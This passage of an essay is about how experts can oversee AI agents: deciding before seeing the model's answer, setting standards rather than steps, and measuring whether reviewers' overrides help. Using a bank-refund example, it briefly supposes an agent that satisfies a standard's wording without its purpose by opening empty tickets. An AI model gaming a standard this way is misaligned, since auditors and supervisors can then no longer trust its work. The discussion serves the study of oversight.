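It is safer for the expert to choose a step before seeing the model's choice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two ways of combining people with AI on ten datasets. In the first, people received the AI's advice, but they seldom changed their answer when the AI disagreed with them and was right. In the second, a person and the AI decided separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. The second method gave better results, although people who saw the AI's advice were better at rejecting it when it was wrong. This could be expensive for long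 runs, because most will need a second expert if the expert and the model agree no more often than two students do.

Experts can also correct the goal and the standard instead of the steps. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof without reading its 17 million lines of code. Specialists had already carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was short enough to read, and two programs confirmed that the code proved that statement.

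At the bank, the supervisor might write "An auditor must be able to match every disputed refund to a ticket opened before it" instead of specifying when to open a ticket. A capable agent can work out the steps and may find a better method than the clerks use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves experts less to correct in the steps themselves.

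The case for correcting standards rests more on argument than on experiment. An agent might also meet a standard's wording without serving its purpose, for example by opening an empty ticket before each refund, which would not help an auditor. The supervisor then has to check the agent's output and tighten the standard. A weaker agent may not know how to meet the standard, so a replacement action is still more useful to it.

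Finally, a company can let the agent improve itself on work that a verifier covers and move its experts to the rest, such as replies to angry customers or claims that fit no policy. Experts can help most there, but false alarms become a problem again because nobody has established which answers failed. The agent may well be less accurate on such work, which would put it on the favourable side of the break-even point, but without a verifier the company doesn't know how accurate the agent is.

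The bank could find out by recording overrides and comparing them with what auditors, courts or customers later establish. It could then act on overrides only from reviewers who improve on the agent for that type of case, like the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. The reviewer in the example would override about 110 of the better agent's 1,000 answers, and only about 30 of those overrides would change whether the answer was right. So the bank would need several thousand reviewed answers to tell confidently whether a reviewer helps or does harm.
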